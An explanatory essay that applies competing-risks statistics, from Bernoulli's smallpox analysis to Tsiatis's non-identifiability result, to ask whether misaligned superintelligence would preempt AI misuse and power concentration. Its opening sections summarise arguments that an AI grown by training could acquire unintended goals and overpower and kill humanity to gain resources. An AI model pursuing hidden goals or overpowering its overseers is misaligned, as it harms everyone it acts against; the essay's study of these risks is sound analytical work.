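# Does misaligned AI preempt other AI catastrophes? Competing risks and the order of arrival

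## What the claim says and who makes it

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish several pathways to disaster. In misalignment, an AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and that conflict with human interests. In misuse, people ask an AI to help them cause large-scale harm, for example by designing a virus, and it does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that capable AI hackers and virologists would "lower barriers for rogue actors". In power concentration, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. For instance, a general who could replace his soldiers with obedient machines would no longer have to worry about mutiny.

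Any of these could end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction is also terminal, meaning that no other pathway can occur after it, because nobody would be left to misuse an AI or rule with one. A worldwide dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe without being terminal, since the dictator might later build an AI that kills everyone.

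Some people expect alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, to fail. Some of them conclude that misuse and power concentration deserve little weight, because a misaligned AI would end humanity before either could cause its own catastrophe. This preemption claim draws mainly on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. The "it" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

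### The four premises

Written out in full, the claim needs four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. It will very probably be misaligned.
3. It will then kill everyone.
4. This will happen before misuse or power concentration causes a terminal event.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for everything except the last. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) lists their reasons for expecting superintelligence: some AI executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics limits intelligence to brains.

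In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, MIRI's main argument for expecting misalignment is that developers "grow" modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training selects for outward behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. *The Problem* compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who ate well, but it instilled a taste for sugar and fat, which matched good nutrition only until people invented junk food.

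An AI with the wrong goals would not need malice to cause human extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and humans use resources and could build a rival AI. On whether humanity could defend itself, MIRI says a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking at ten thousand times human speed, who would do about two hundred years of scientific work each week.

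Kraus doubts that the book settles how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would win. But granting both points would not establish the preemption claim, which also needs a premise about which catastrophe comes first. The book's title is a conditional about what happens once somebody builds superintelligence, so it leaves open what happens before then. Someone could accept it with complete confidence and still expect an engineered pandemic to strike first. If "someone will build superintelligence" is meant as a flat prediction, it assumes without argument that nothing terminal happens in the meantime.

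Two different arguments could fill the gap. One is about control: nobody can use a superintelligence to commit mass murder or to rule the world if nobody can make it obey. This disposes of any misuse or seizure of power that would run through superintelligence itself. It does nothing about weaker AI that still follows orders. For that, the claim needs an argument about time, namely that the window between AI that enables catastrophic misuse or a seizure of power and AI that could overpower humanity will be short. (Some writers would shrink the gap from the other side, by arguing that any AI able to help people cause extinction would be dangerous by itself.)

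Both arguments appear in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), written just after OpenAI was founded. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely so that no single company or villain could dominate with it, and an interviewer had asked them whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since any human control over such a system was more than he dared expect. He also expected that in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from animal-level to far beyond human within weeks, there would be little time between the first useful AI and the point where "nobody 'has' the AIs at all". He limited this timing argument to a hard takeoff. If AI instead improves slowly, he wrote, people will end up with many roughly equal AIs that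 they can adjust until the AIs cooperate, and then "we have to worry about who controls those AIs".

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI have written

The texts closest to the source of the claim are less explicit about order than Alexander was. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, hosted on MIRI's website, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with a human-like breadth of ability) to be lethal. In the third item, he argues that the first time anyone runs an unaligned system intelligent enough to be dangerous, everyone dies, and "we don't get to try again". This means that misaligned AI is terminal, but it does not place the event before or after any other. In the next item, he predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. His worry there is that less careful developers will lose control of their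 own AGI, so the passage adds to the people who might cause a misalignment catastrophe but does not address deliberate misuse.

Near the end, Yudkowsky compares AI developers to the builders of a bridge that leads to a pot of gold. He complains of "some noise" about keeping the gold "in the correct hands" and none about whether the steel will hold. A reader can fairly infer that he thinks arguments over who controls AI are premature. But he is describing what developers neglect, and he only implies preemption.

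MIRI's *The Problem* comes closer. It says that everyone dies whether the builder of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, and that the builder does not "have" the ASI, since "the ASI has you". This is the strongest form of the control argument, and it excludes the possibility of a tyrant ruling by means of superintelligence. *The Problem* is much less definite about timing. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. A great deal could happen in two decades with AI that does obey. *The Problem* therefore asserts preemption for catastrophes that depend on a controlled superintelligence, and at most suggests it for other AI catastrophes.

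The book's central claim, as Kraus quotes it, is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on when this might happen. Their fictional scenario opens as an AI called Sable finishes training, so it has no earlier period in which terrorists or an ambitious government might act. Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman AI, and his examples of what might happen include bioterrorism.

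In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said he could tell a story in which less than two years remain and another in which there are twelve. He called both "moot" because people should start preparing either way. That seems right about preparation, but which catastrophe comes first depends almost entirely on whether there are two years or twelve. Soares also said that superintelligence need not arrive on one particular day, and that an AI able to automate AI research might set everything off within a month, "or maybe not". A gradual arrival would leave more time for people to do harm with systems they still control.

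The book's online supplement comes closest to stating priorities. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares answers people who advise campaigners to talk about job loss or AI-assisted bioterrorism because these sound less strange. He treats such problems as secondary to superintelligence and writes of the companies racing to build it, "If they get there, everyone dies." Yet he calls job loss and bioterrorism "real issues in their own right". He gives four reasons for focusing on superintelligence. Audiences notice when a speaker is hiding the real worry, elected officials respond well to the direct message, the problems mostly need different remedies, and time may be short. None of these reasons depends on superintelligence arriving before a bioterrorist succeeds.

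*Moral hazards in AGI development*, an older entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, ranks the dangers by difficulty. It considers developers who might be tempted to use an advanced AI to declare themselves "God-Emperors". According to the entry, this temptation is one reason to want an AI that takes no human orders in the long run, but the "far more difficult" safety issues rule out building the first AGI that way. This ranking doesn't establish which danger would come first. The entry also discusses countermeasures to the temptation, and recommends that both programmers and overseers approve any task before the AI carries it out.

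Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a similar distinction in 2026. He told Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a concern "separate from" the existential risks that take up much of his time, and he questioned whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Together, these statements imply that misaligned superintelligence is the most likely and the worst outcome, and that nobody could control it. Readers mostly have to infer the rest of the claim, that nothing done with weaker AI will be terminal in the meantime. Alexander has since written, in his review of the book for Astral Codex Ten, that people who name some other danger as the real one overlook that "the danger could easily be both".

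### Three conclusions that people draw

People use the preemption claim to support three conclusions, often without separating them: that misuse and power concentration make up a small share of the total risk, that they would be minor dangers even if researchers solved alignment, and that they deserve little effort now.

The conclusion about shares follows from the premises. In *The Problem*, MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. The document doesn't break the figure down by cause, but misaligned superintelligence is the only cause of extinction it argues for. If misalignment accounts for the whole figure, less than 10% remains for misuse, power concentration and a good outcome combined.

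Misuse and power concentration can make up a small share of existential risk from AI today and still be very dangerous once AI is aligned. To use invented numbers, if misaligned AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and in half of the remaining cases somebody uses an obedient AI to cause an existential catastrophe, then misuse and power concentration contribute 5 percentage points to a total risk of 95%, a share of about 5%. If researchers then solve alignment, and the same even odds apply to the cases in which misaligned AI would have killed everyone, the risk from people rises from 5% to 50%. If the odds were one in fifty instead, the share would also have been small, but the risk after alignment would be only 2%. A small share is therefore compatible with either a high or a low risk after alignment. Statisticians call the 5% a crude risk, since it describes a pathway while the others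 are also operating, and the 50% a net risk, since it describes the pathway with the others removed.

Yudkowsky's own account of success makes the larger figure hard to dismiss. In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's site, he argues that whoever first aligns a powerful AI must use it for some act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example, which he says he does not actually advocate, is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. A group able to do that already has the kind of power that the power-concentration pathway is about. He also writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", a standard that a lasting tyranny would meet.

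Anyone who wants to call these dangers minor in a world with aligned AI therefore needs another argument. Alexander offered one on Slate Star Codex, based on how bad the outcomes are. He would prefer constitutional government to a secret Google takeover of the world, but he could not put such a takeover on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race. That comparison may persuade people who picture a mild ruler who eventually gives up power. It is much weaker against permanent and brutal rule, which would be an existential catastrophe by definition. Alexander also granted in the same essay that "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil" if AIs could outgrow the US military very quickly while remaining well-behaved.

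The conclusion about effort requires a further step, because the size of a danger doesn't determine how much good an extra year of work on it would do. Yudkowsky's own views are the clearest example. He thinks misalignment is overwhelmingly the largest danger, but also that a billion dollars given to the existing field of alignment research "would produce mostly noise". MIRI's response is to seek an international halt to AI development.

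Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some problems that an aligned superintelligence could solve later and others that must be dealt with before then. Agreements to share power after AGI arrives are in the second group, because they are feasible only before AI progress accelerates sharply. If people put off these agreements because they expect alignment to fail, and it succeeds, they will have missed their chance to make them.

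Work on one pathway can also change another, for better or worse. MIRI proposes an "off switch", an arrangement for finding and shutting down advanced AI projects worldwide, and expects it to help with lesser AI mishaps as well. But *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes a conflict in which some risks call for restricting the most capable models to governments or trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power calls for wider access and for openness about how governments and AI companies use their systems. People who design such restrictions to prevent misalignment have to decide who the trusted parties are and what limits they face, even if they think power concentration is a small part of the total risk.

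## How statistics counts risks that cut each other off

### Bernoulli's smallpox problem

Mathematicians first worked on risks of this kind because of smallpox. In 1760 people in France were arguing about inoculation, in which a doctor gave a healthy person a mild case of the disease. This usually protected the person for life but sometimes killed them. Daniel Bernoulli, a mathematician and physicist in Basel, wanted to show that the benefit was worth the danger, so he asked how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox.

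A child who escapes smallpox at three may die of something else at four, so crossing the smallpox deaths off the records would give the wrong answer. In his memoir, available in English in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, Bernoulli followed 1,300 imaginary newborns through a table of deaths by age from the astronomer Edmond Halley. He assumed that each year one in eight of the people who had not yet had smallpox caught it, and that one in eight of those who caught it died of it. From these rates he calculated the smallpox deaths at each age, and he attributed the remaining deaths to other diseases.

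He then rebuilt the table without smallpox. In the first year smallpox killed about 17 of the children and 1,000 survived, so without it 1,017 would have reached their first birthday. Other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000 in the second year. At the same rate they would have killed about 135 of the 1,017. He repeated this calculation for each later year. By age 24, smallpox had killed about 98 of the original 1,300, but removing it left only about 80 more people alive at that age, because the other 18 or so would have died of something else by then. Life expectancy at birth rose from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

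The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the memoir within months, and Bernoulli complained in a letter about d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes". But d'Alembert had also found a more general method. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) explains that this method works for any cause of death, whereas Bernoulli's works only for infections that leave survivors immune.

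Both methods assume that the causes of death are independent. Bernoulli wrote that deaths from other diseases were "undoubtedly proportional" to the number of people alive, whether or not those people had had smallpox. If smallpox had mainly killed sickly children, the children saved from it would have died of other things faster than average, and the true gain would have been smaller than he calculated. Dietz and Heesterbeek call independence the key assumption in the model and think it needs to be modified.

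### Hazards and crude risk

In modern notation, let T be the time of the first terminal event, whatever its cause. The survival function S(t) is the probability that no such event has happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.30 per year is not quite a 30% chance each year. The chance on any one day is about 0.30/365, but the event can happen only once, so over a whole year the chance comes to 1 − e^(−0.30), or about 26%. In general, survival falls as the hazard accumulates:

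S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

When there are several possible causes, each has a cause-specific hazard hₖ(t), the rate at which cause k strikes at time t in a world that nothing has struck before. These add up to the total hazard h(t). The probability that cause k has struck by time t, and struck first, is its cumulative incidence Fₖ(t). This is the same thing as its crude risk:

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

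The crude risk of cause k by time t is found by multiplying the chance that the world has survived to each moment u between now and t by the hazard of cause k at that moment, then adding up the results. Espuny-Pujol (2026) gives this formula in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, along with a way to check the results: the crude risks of all the causes should add up to the total risk, 1 − S(t).

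The S(u) in the formula includes every hazard, so the crude risk of misuse depends on how dangerous misalignment is. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical cancer drug that does nothing for cancer but makes fatal heart disease more likely. Fewer patients will die of cancer, because more of them will die of heart disease first. Anyone who looked only at cancer deaths might conclude that the drug worked.

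The net risk leaves the other causes out. If the causes are independent, it is the risk that cause k's own hazard would produce alone:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u) du)

This is never smaller than the crude risk, because nothing else can get in first.

### Three pathways over ten years

Suppose that the hazard of misalignment is 0.30 per year, that of misuse 0.02 and that of power concentration 0.03, and that all three stay constant for ten years. These numbers are invented, and they favour the preemption claim, since misalignment is fifteen times as likely as misuse to strike at any moment. Suppose too that the pathways are independent and that all three are terminal. (If power concentration is not terminal, the risks are what statisticians call semi-competing, meaning that one event rules out the other but not the reverse. Counting only first events would then understate how often misalignment happens.)

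With constant hazards the integral has a simple solution, which Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, use for an imaginary drug trial. The crude risk of a cause is its share of the total hazard multiplied by the total risk:

Fₖ(t) = (hₖ / h) × (1 − e^(−ht))

Here the total hazard is 0.35, so the total risk over ten years is 1 − e^(−3.5), or 97.0%. Misuse accounts for 0.02/0.35 of that risk, or about 5.5 percentage points.

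| Pathway | Yearly hazard | Crude risk | Net risk | Crude risk if misalignment is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.30 | 83.1% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Misuse | 0.02 | 5.5% | 18.1% | 15.7% |
| Power concentration | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.9% | 23.6% |
| Any of the three | 0.35 | 97.0% | – | 39.3% |

One can picture a thousand possible histories that all start today. In the first year, misalignment ends about 253 of them, power concentration 25 and misuse 17. About 705 reach the second year and 497 the third. Misuse is as dangerous in the ninth year as in the first, but by then only about 61 histories remain. More than half of misuse catastrophes happen in the first two years. The crude risk of misuse stays low because misalignment has usually ended the history first.

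Now suppose that researchers solve alignment and the misalignment hazard drops to zero. The total risk is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. Subtracting the crude risk of misalignment from the original total would give only 13.9%, which leaves out later catastrophes in the 831 histories that misalignment would have ended. Those histories now continue, and misuse or power concentration ends about 255 of them within the ten years. D'Alembert's method gives the same total risk. It multiplies the original survival probability, 3.0%, by e raised to the accumulated hazard of the removed cause, 0.30 × 10 = 3, which gives a survival probability of 60.7%.

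The net risks of misuse and power concentration, 18.1% and 25.9%, add up to 44.0%, more than the 39.3% combined risk that remains when only misalignment is removed. The sum is higher because each net risk is calculated with both other pathways removed, so it leaves out the competition between misuse and power concentration.

Subtraction also fails for misuse and power concentration. Together they cause 13.9 percentage points of the total risk, but removing both and leaving misalignment would lower the total only from 97.0% to 95.0%. In most of the histories they would have ended, misalignment causes a catastrophe later in the decade instead. People who make the preemption claim mean this when they say that preventing misuse would mostly buy time, and with these hazards they are right.

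The size of these effects depends on the total risk. Over a single year, removing misalignment leaves a risk of 4.9%, while subtraction gives 4.2%. The gap is small because few worlds suffer a first catastrophe in that time, and fewer still would have suffered a second soon after. Someone who thinks the total risk from AI is a few per cent can therefore treat crude and net risks as nearly the same. The distinction matters most to people who make the preemption claim, because they expect near-certain doom.

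Partial progress has similar effects. Halving the misalignment hazard to 0.15 lowers the total risk to 86.5% but raises the crude risk of misuse from 5.5% to 8.6%, even though misuse is no more dangerous than before. Doubling the misalignment hazard from 0.30 to 0.60 lowers the crude risk of misuse to 3.1%, so a fall in that risk can mean that misalignment has become more dangerous.

In an imaginary trial by Koller and colleagues, a treatment cuts the hazard from the disease under study from 1 on placebo to 0.6, and the hazard from all other causes from 0.5 to 0.4. Yet the crude risk of death from other causes, meaning the share of patients who eventually die of them, rises from a third to two fifths. Similarly, an AI safety measure that greatly reduced misalignment and slightly reduced misuse could leave misuse with a larger crude risk than before, and anyone who looked only at that risk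 would wrongly blame the measure.

### Why censoring overstates a risk

Medical researchers often confuse crude and net risks. Some patients move away before a study ends, and others are still healthy when it does. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the researchers know the patient was well up to a certain date but not what happened next. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of estimating survival, assumes that censored patients went on to face the same risks as the patients still under observation.

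Many researchers who study a single disease treat patients who die of other causes as censored, as they do patients who move to another city. Their calculation then assumes that all these patients could still develop the disease, at the same rate as the people still in the study. That is often reasonable for somebody who has moved, but a dead patient can no longer develop the disease. The result is an estimate of the net risk, and readers who take it for the actual chance of getting the disease will overestimate that chance.

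Espuny-Pujol gives an example with 100 transplant patients, of whom 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing. The crude risk of relapse is 30%. If all the deaths come first, 60 patients remain when the relapses begin, and half of them relapse, so the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the risk at 50%. If all the relapses come first, the method gives the correct 30%, because nobody has died yet. Both cases have the same number of deaths, so the size of the error depends on the order of events. The shares of the AI pathways also depend on that order.

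The mistake is common even in leading medical journals. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies from such journals, all of populations in which competing risks were likely, and found that 24 had used Kaplan–Meier estimates in this way.

Nobody can run a Kaplan–Meier analysis on AI catastrophes, but a forecaster can make the same mistake by estimating the risk from each pathway as if the others did not exist and then adding the estimates. In the ten-year example, this gives 95.0% + 18.1% + 25.9%, or about 139%. With smaller hazards, the sum would stay below 100% and the mistake would be harder to notice.

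Net risks are still useful, as long as they aren't mistaken for crude ones. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes two effects a treatment can have on a disease. The total effect includes any change that occurs because the treatment makes patients more or less likely to die of something else first, and the direct effect excludes it. In the AI example, halving the misalignment hazard has a total effect on misuse of about three percentage points and no direct effect. Someone predicting what will happen needs the total effect, while the direct effect shows whether misuse itself has become more dangerous.

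### What Tsiatis proved

The net risks in the example depend on the assumption that the pathways are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no amount of data on what strikes first and when is enough to test that assumption.

He imagined that every laboratory animal has a potential survival time for each possible cause of death, the age at which it would die if that were the only cause. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages. If heart disease kills it at ten, the record doesn't show whether pneumonia would have killed it at eleven or at thirty. Researchers never see two potential survival times for the same animal, so they can't check whether animals prone to one disease are also prone to the other.

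Tsiatis's proof starts from the assumption that researchers know all the crude risks perfectly. They can then calculate each cause-specific hazard by dividing the rate at which that cause's crude risk is growing by the fraction of animals still alive. Next, they can invent a population in which the potential survival times are independent and have exactly these hazards. The invented population will have the same crude risks as the real one, however strongly the real causes of death depend on each other. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be false.

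The resulting errors can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, animals face two diseases, and those that would escape one for a long time tend to be those that the other would kill early. If the first disease were the only danger, 37% of the animals would survive to age ten. Researchers who had perfect data but assumed the two risks were independent would estimate only 14%.

In the AI example, the crude risks in the table therefore fit many different net risks. If misuse would not have struck within ten years in any of the histories that another pathway ended, its net risk equals its crude risk, 5.5%. If it would have struck within that time in all of them, its net risk is 97.0%. Assuming independence gives 18.1%, but the crude risks alone cannot rule out any value between 5.5% and 97.0%.

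If misalignment were removed, the remaining risk could similarly be anywhere from 13.9% to 97.0%. Subtraction gives the lowest figure, 13.9%, which is correct only if no world saved from misalignment suffers another catastrophe before the decade ends.

D. R. Cox had noticed a version of the problem in 1959, and the statistician Martin Crowder later called it an "identifiability crisis" (recounted in Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013, *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*). Researchers have since found partial solutions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which information about individuals, such as their age or treatment, makes it possible to recover the net risks.

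These methods replace independence with other assumptions, for example that a characteristic affects one cause of death but not another. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes any assumption that narrows the range of answers as untestable. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026), however, presents a model whose assumptions some patterns of data would contradict. Even with that model, researchers need records of many individuals who differ from one another, and they can observe only one human civilisation.

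A net risk also depends on how the other causes disappear. Koller and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds without deaths from lung cancer. In one, a new chemotherapy cures lung cancer and does nothing else. In the other, people have stopped smoking, so fewer die of heart disease too. How long people would live without lung cancer depends on which world is meant. "The risk of misuse without misalignment" is ambiguous in the same way. A technique that makes AI reliably obedient would leave plenty of AI for people to misuse, whereas a lasting worldwide halt to AI development would also remove much of the danger from misuse.

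### A history that happens only once

Bernoulli could look up smallpox deaths in Berlin or Vienna, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and nobody would survive to record one that killed everyone. The thousand histories above only illustrate degrees of belief. A hazard of 0.30 for misalignment is someone's estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe soon, supposing that no catastrophe has happened before then.

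The arithmetic still applies, because it follows from the rules of probability, not from data. The crude risks a person assigns must add up to their total risk, and no net risk can be smaller than its crude risk. Someone who gives misalignment a crude risk of 90% and misuse a 20% chance has therefore either contradicted themselves or means the 20% as a net risk.

The estimation methods don't carry over because they all need many cases. Uncertainty about the hazard also becomes more important. A person might estimate the hazard at 0.30 because they are confident of that rate, or because they are torn between two theories. Suppose the torn person thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with a hazard of zero, and that it is hard, with a hazard of 0.60. Both people have an average hazard of 0.30, but the torn person's crude risk of misalignment over the decade is only 46%, compared with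 83% for the confident one. The torn person's risk is lower because they see a 50% chance that misalignment poses no danger. After one year without a catastrophe, their probability that alignment is hard should fall from 50% to about 35%, and their hazard from 0.30 to about 0.21. The confident person has no reason to change their estimate. Forecasters therefore have to state both a yearly risk of misalignment and whether they would still believe it after several years without a catastrophe.

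Tsiatis's result has a counterpart for beliefs. Even if a forecaster gave a complete and consistent set of probabilities for which AI catastrophe will come first and when, we could not infer how dangerous they think misuse would be in a world with aligned AI. We cannot infer it from MIRI's figure for extinction either, and a more detailed forecast of the same kind would not help. The only way to find out is to ask the forecaster directly and specify how the alignment problem was solved.

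The forecaster can at least use evidence that Tsiatis left out. He assumed that researchers knew only the time and cause of each animal's death, and he concluded that a realistic analysis would have to look more closely at the biology. For AI, the corresponding evidence is about how each kind of catastrophe would happen, such as how hard it is to make a pathogen with an AI's help, or what has stopped earlier attempts to seize power. This evidence can support an estimate of what people would do with an AI that obeyed them, even though none of it is a record of which catastrophe came first.

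## How arrival order changes each pathway's share

In the ten-year example, all three pathways were dangerous from the first day, but the preemption claim is about pathways that become dangerous at different times. The simplest way to see the effect of timing is to suppose that one danger ends before the next begins. The inputs in the following examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

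### Two stages in either order

Suppose that humanity must get through two independent stages. One is the arrival of superintelligence, which is misaligned and fatal 90% of the time. The other combines misuse and power concentration, and is fatal 50% of the time. If superintelligence comes first, the crude risks are 90% for misalignment and 5% for the other pathways, as in the earlier example. If superintelligence comes second, the other pathways have a crude risk of 50%, and misalignment is fatal in 90% of the remaining cases, which gives it a crude risk of 45%.

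The total risk is 95% in either order, because humanity survives only by getting through both stages, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. In 450 out of 1,000 histories, both stages would be fatal if humanity reached them. Misalignment alone would be fatal in another 450, the other pathways alone in 50, and neither in the last 50. The order only determines which danger ends the 450 histories in which both would be fatal. The other pathways' share of the total risk is about 5% if misalignment comes first and 53% if it comes second, so a person can move between those figures without changing their estimate of how deadly either stage is.

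The total is the same in both orders only if every history that survives one stage goes on to the other, both kinds of catastrophe are terminal, and surviving one stage does not make the other any more or less dangerous. The two risks need not be independent. If the same careless societies tended to fail at both stages, the overlap would be larger and the total lower, but still the same in both orders.

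The assumption that survival changes nothing is doubtful, because an aligned superintelligence might make the world much safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument about advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and superintelligence, but a superintelligence that comes first and goes well could help reduce or eliminate the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

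If an aligned superintelligence removes all the other dangers in the two-stage example, the total risk is 90% when superintelligence comes first and 95% when it comes second. If misalignment were fatal only 10% of the time, the risks would be 10% and 55%. So Bostrom's argument is strongest for people who expect alignment to succeed, and very weak for people who expect it to fail. It also requires the aligned system to serve everyone. Bostrom lists its creators building it to serve only themselves as one way superintelligence could go wrong. In that case, solving alignment would give them the means to rule.

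Getting superintelligence first may also mean getting it before anyone knows how to align it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls trying to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies a "reordering" strategy, and sees the lost time for alignment research as its main problem. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies this century at about 8%, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates.

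On those figures, building superintelligence at once carries a total risk of 50%, assuming an aligned one would remove every other danger. Waiting five years means facing the 8% risk from other dangers first and then a 45% risk from AI, for a total of 49.4%. Waiting is slightly safer, even though this calculation counts a century's worth of other risk in those five years. McAleese prefers to change the order without hurrying AI, by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones.

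### A window before superintelligence

Misuse is hard to treat as a stage that humanity passes through once, because people can try again every year after AI that can help someone make a pathogen becomes widely available. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* separates state risks from step risks, a distinction it traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes from a transition and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because he expects it either to cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives or to prevent all later ones.

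A slightly more realistic model therefore has a window of w years in which the other pathways carry a combined terminal hazard of 2% a year. At the end of the window somebody builds superintelligence, which is fatal with probability p. If it isn't fatal, the survivors face a 50% risk from the other pathways. Let S be the chance of getting through the window, which is e^(−0.02w). The crude risks are:

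- other pathways during the window: 1 − S
- misalignment: S × p
- other pathways afterwards: S × (1 − p) × 0.5

With p at 0.9, close to what people who make the preemption claim believe, three lengths of window give these results:

| Window | Other pathways first | Misalignment | Other pathways afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.9% | 86.5% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 73.7% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
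| 20 years | 33.0% | 60.3% | 3.4% | 96.6% |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Lengthening the window from two years to twenty cuts the crude risk of misalignment by 26 percentage points, even though superintelligence is just as deadly. The total risk of catastrophe hardly changes, because most of the histories that the other pathways now end would have ended in catastrophe anyway. The two-year window roughly matches what the preemption claim describes. But someone who believes superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone would still have to accept that, with a twenty-year window, misuse and power concentration cause more than a third of all catastrophes.

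If the window stays at two years but p falls to 0.1, the other pathways' combined risk, before and after superintelligence, rises from 8.7% to 47.2%. Of that 47.2%, 43.2 points come after superintelligence. The next table gives their combined risk for a wider range of beliefs.

| Window | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.7% | 27.9% | 47.2% |
| 10 years | 22.2% | 38.6% | 55.0% |
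| 20 years | 36.3% | 49.7% | 63.1% |

The length of the window matters a great deal if alignment is nearly sure to fail, because the other pathways then have little chance to cause the catastrophe after the window closes. If p were 1, only the window would matter. If the window is likely to be short, the difficulty of alignment matters more than a few extra years would. With p at 0.9, the window would have to last about 31 years before the other pathways were as likely as misalignment to cause the catastrophe. With p below one third, they are more likely to cause it even if there is no window.

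This last result depends heavily on the 50% risk after superintelligence. If the survivors faced a risk of only 2%, then a two-year window and a p of 0.1 would give the other pathways a combined risk of less than 6%. One reason to doubt such a low figure is that alignment doesn't settle whose wishes the AI will follow. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum essay, describes a moment, after the technical problem is solved, when a person or a small group will decide the future of the universe. Nobody has a good way to quantify how badly they might decide.

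Here, p has to be the chance that the superintelligence somebody actually builds is fatal. That chance can be high even when researchers know how to build a safe one, because, as *alignment is not all you need*, another forum essay, points out, companies racing to deploy first might not use a solution to alignment properly.

A short window can still carry a large risk, because the formulas depend only on the window's length multiplied by the hazard. Two years at 20% a year have the same effect as twenty years at 2% a year. If fast AI progress shortens the window, the systems available during it may also become dangerous faster, and governments would have less time to prepare defences. To support the preemption claim, a forecaster has to argue that the total hazard over the window is small.

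The 2% is high for the other pathways compared with existing estimates. McAleese, using Ord's figures, puts the state risk from sources such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters at about 0.003% a year. Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics this century, if spread evenly, is about 0.03% a year, or about 0.7% over twenty years. *Superintelligence 27*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he too judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. But an even spread is a poor guide to the years when AI first becomes able to help attackers engineer a pandemic, and Ord's pandemic figure leaves out seizures of power.

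### Catastrophes that are not terminal

The 2% hazard covers only terminal events, and most disasters people fear from misuse would not be terminal. A pandemic that killed ten million people would leave AI companies and their data centres in place. A dictator who took over the world might continue the race to superintelligence, perhaps with less caution than the governments he replaced. Neither would prevent a misaligned AI from killing everyone a few years later.

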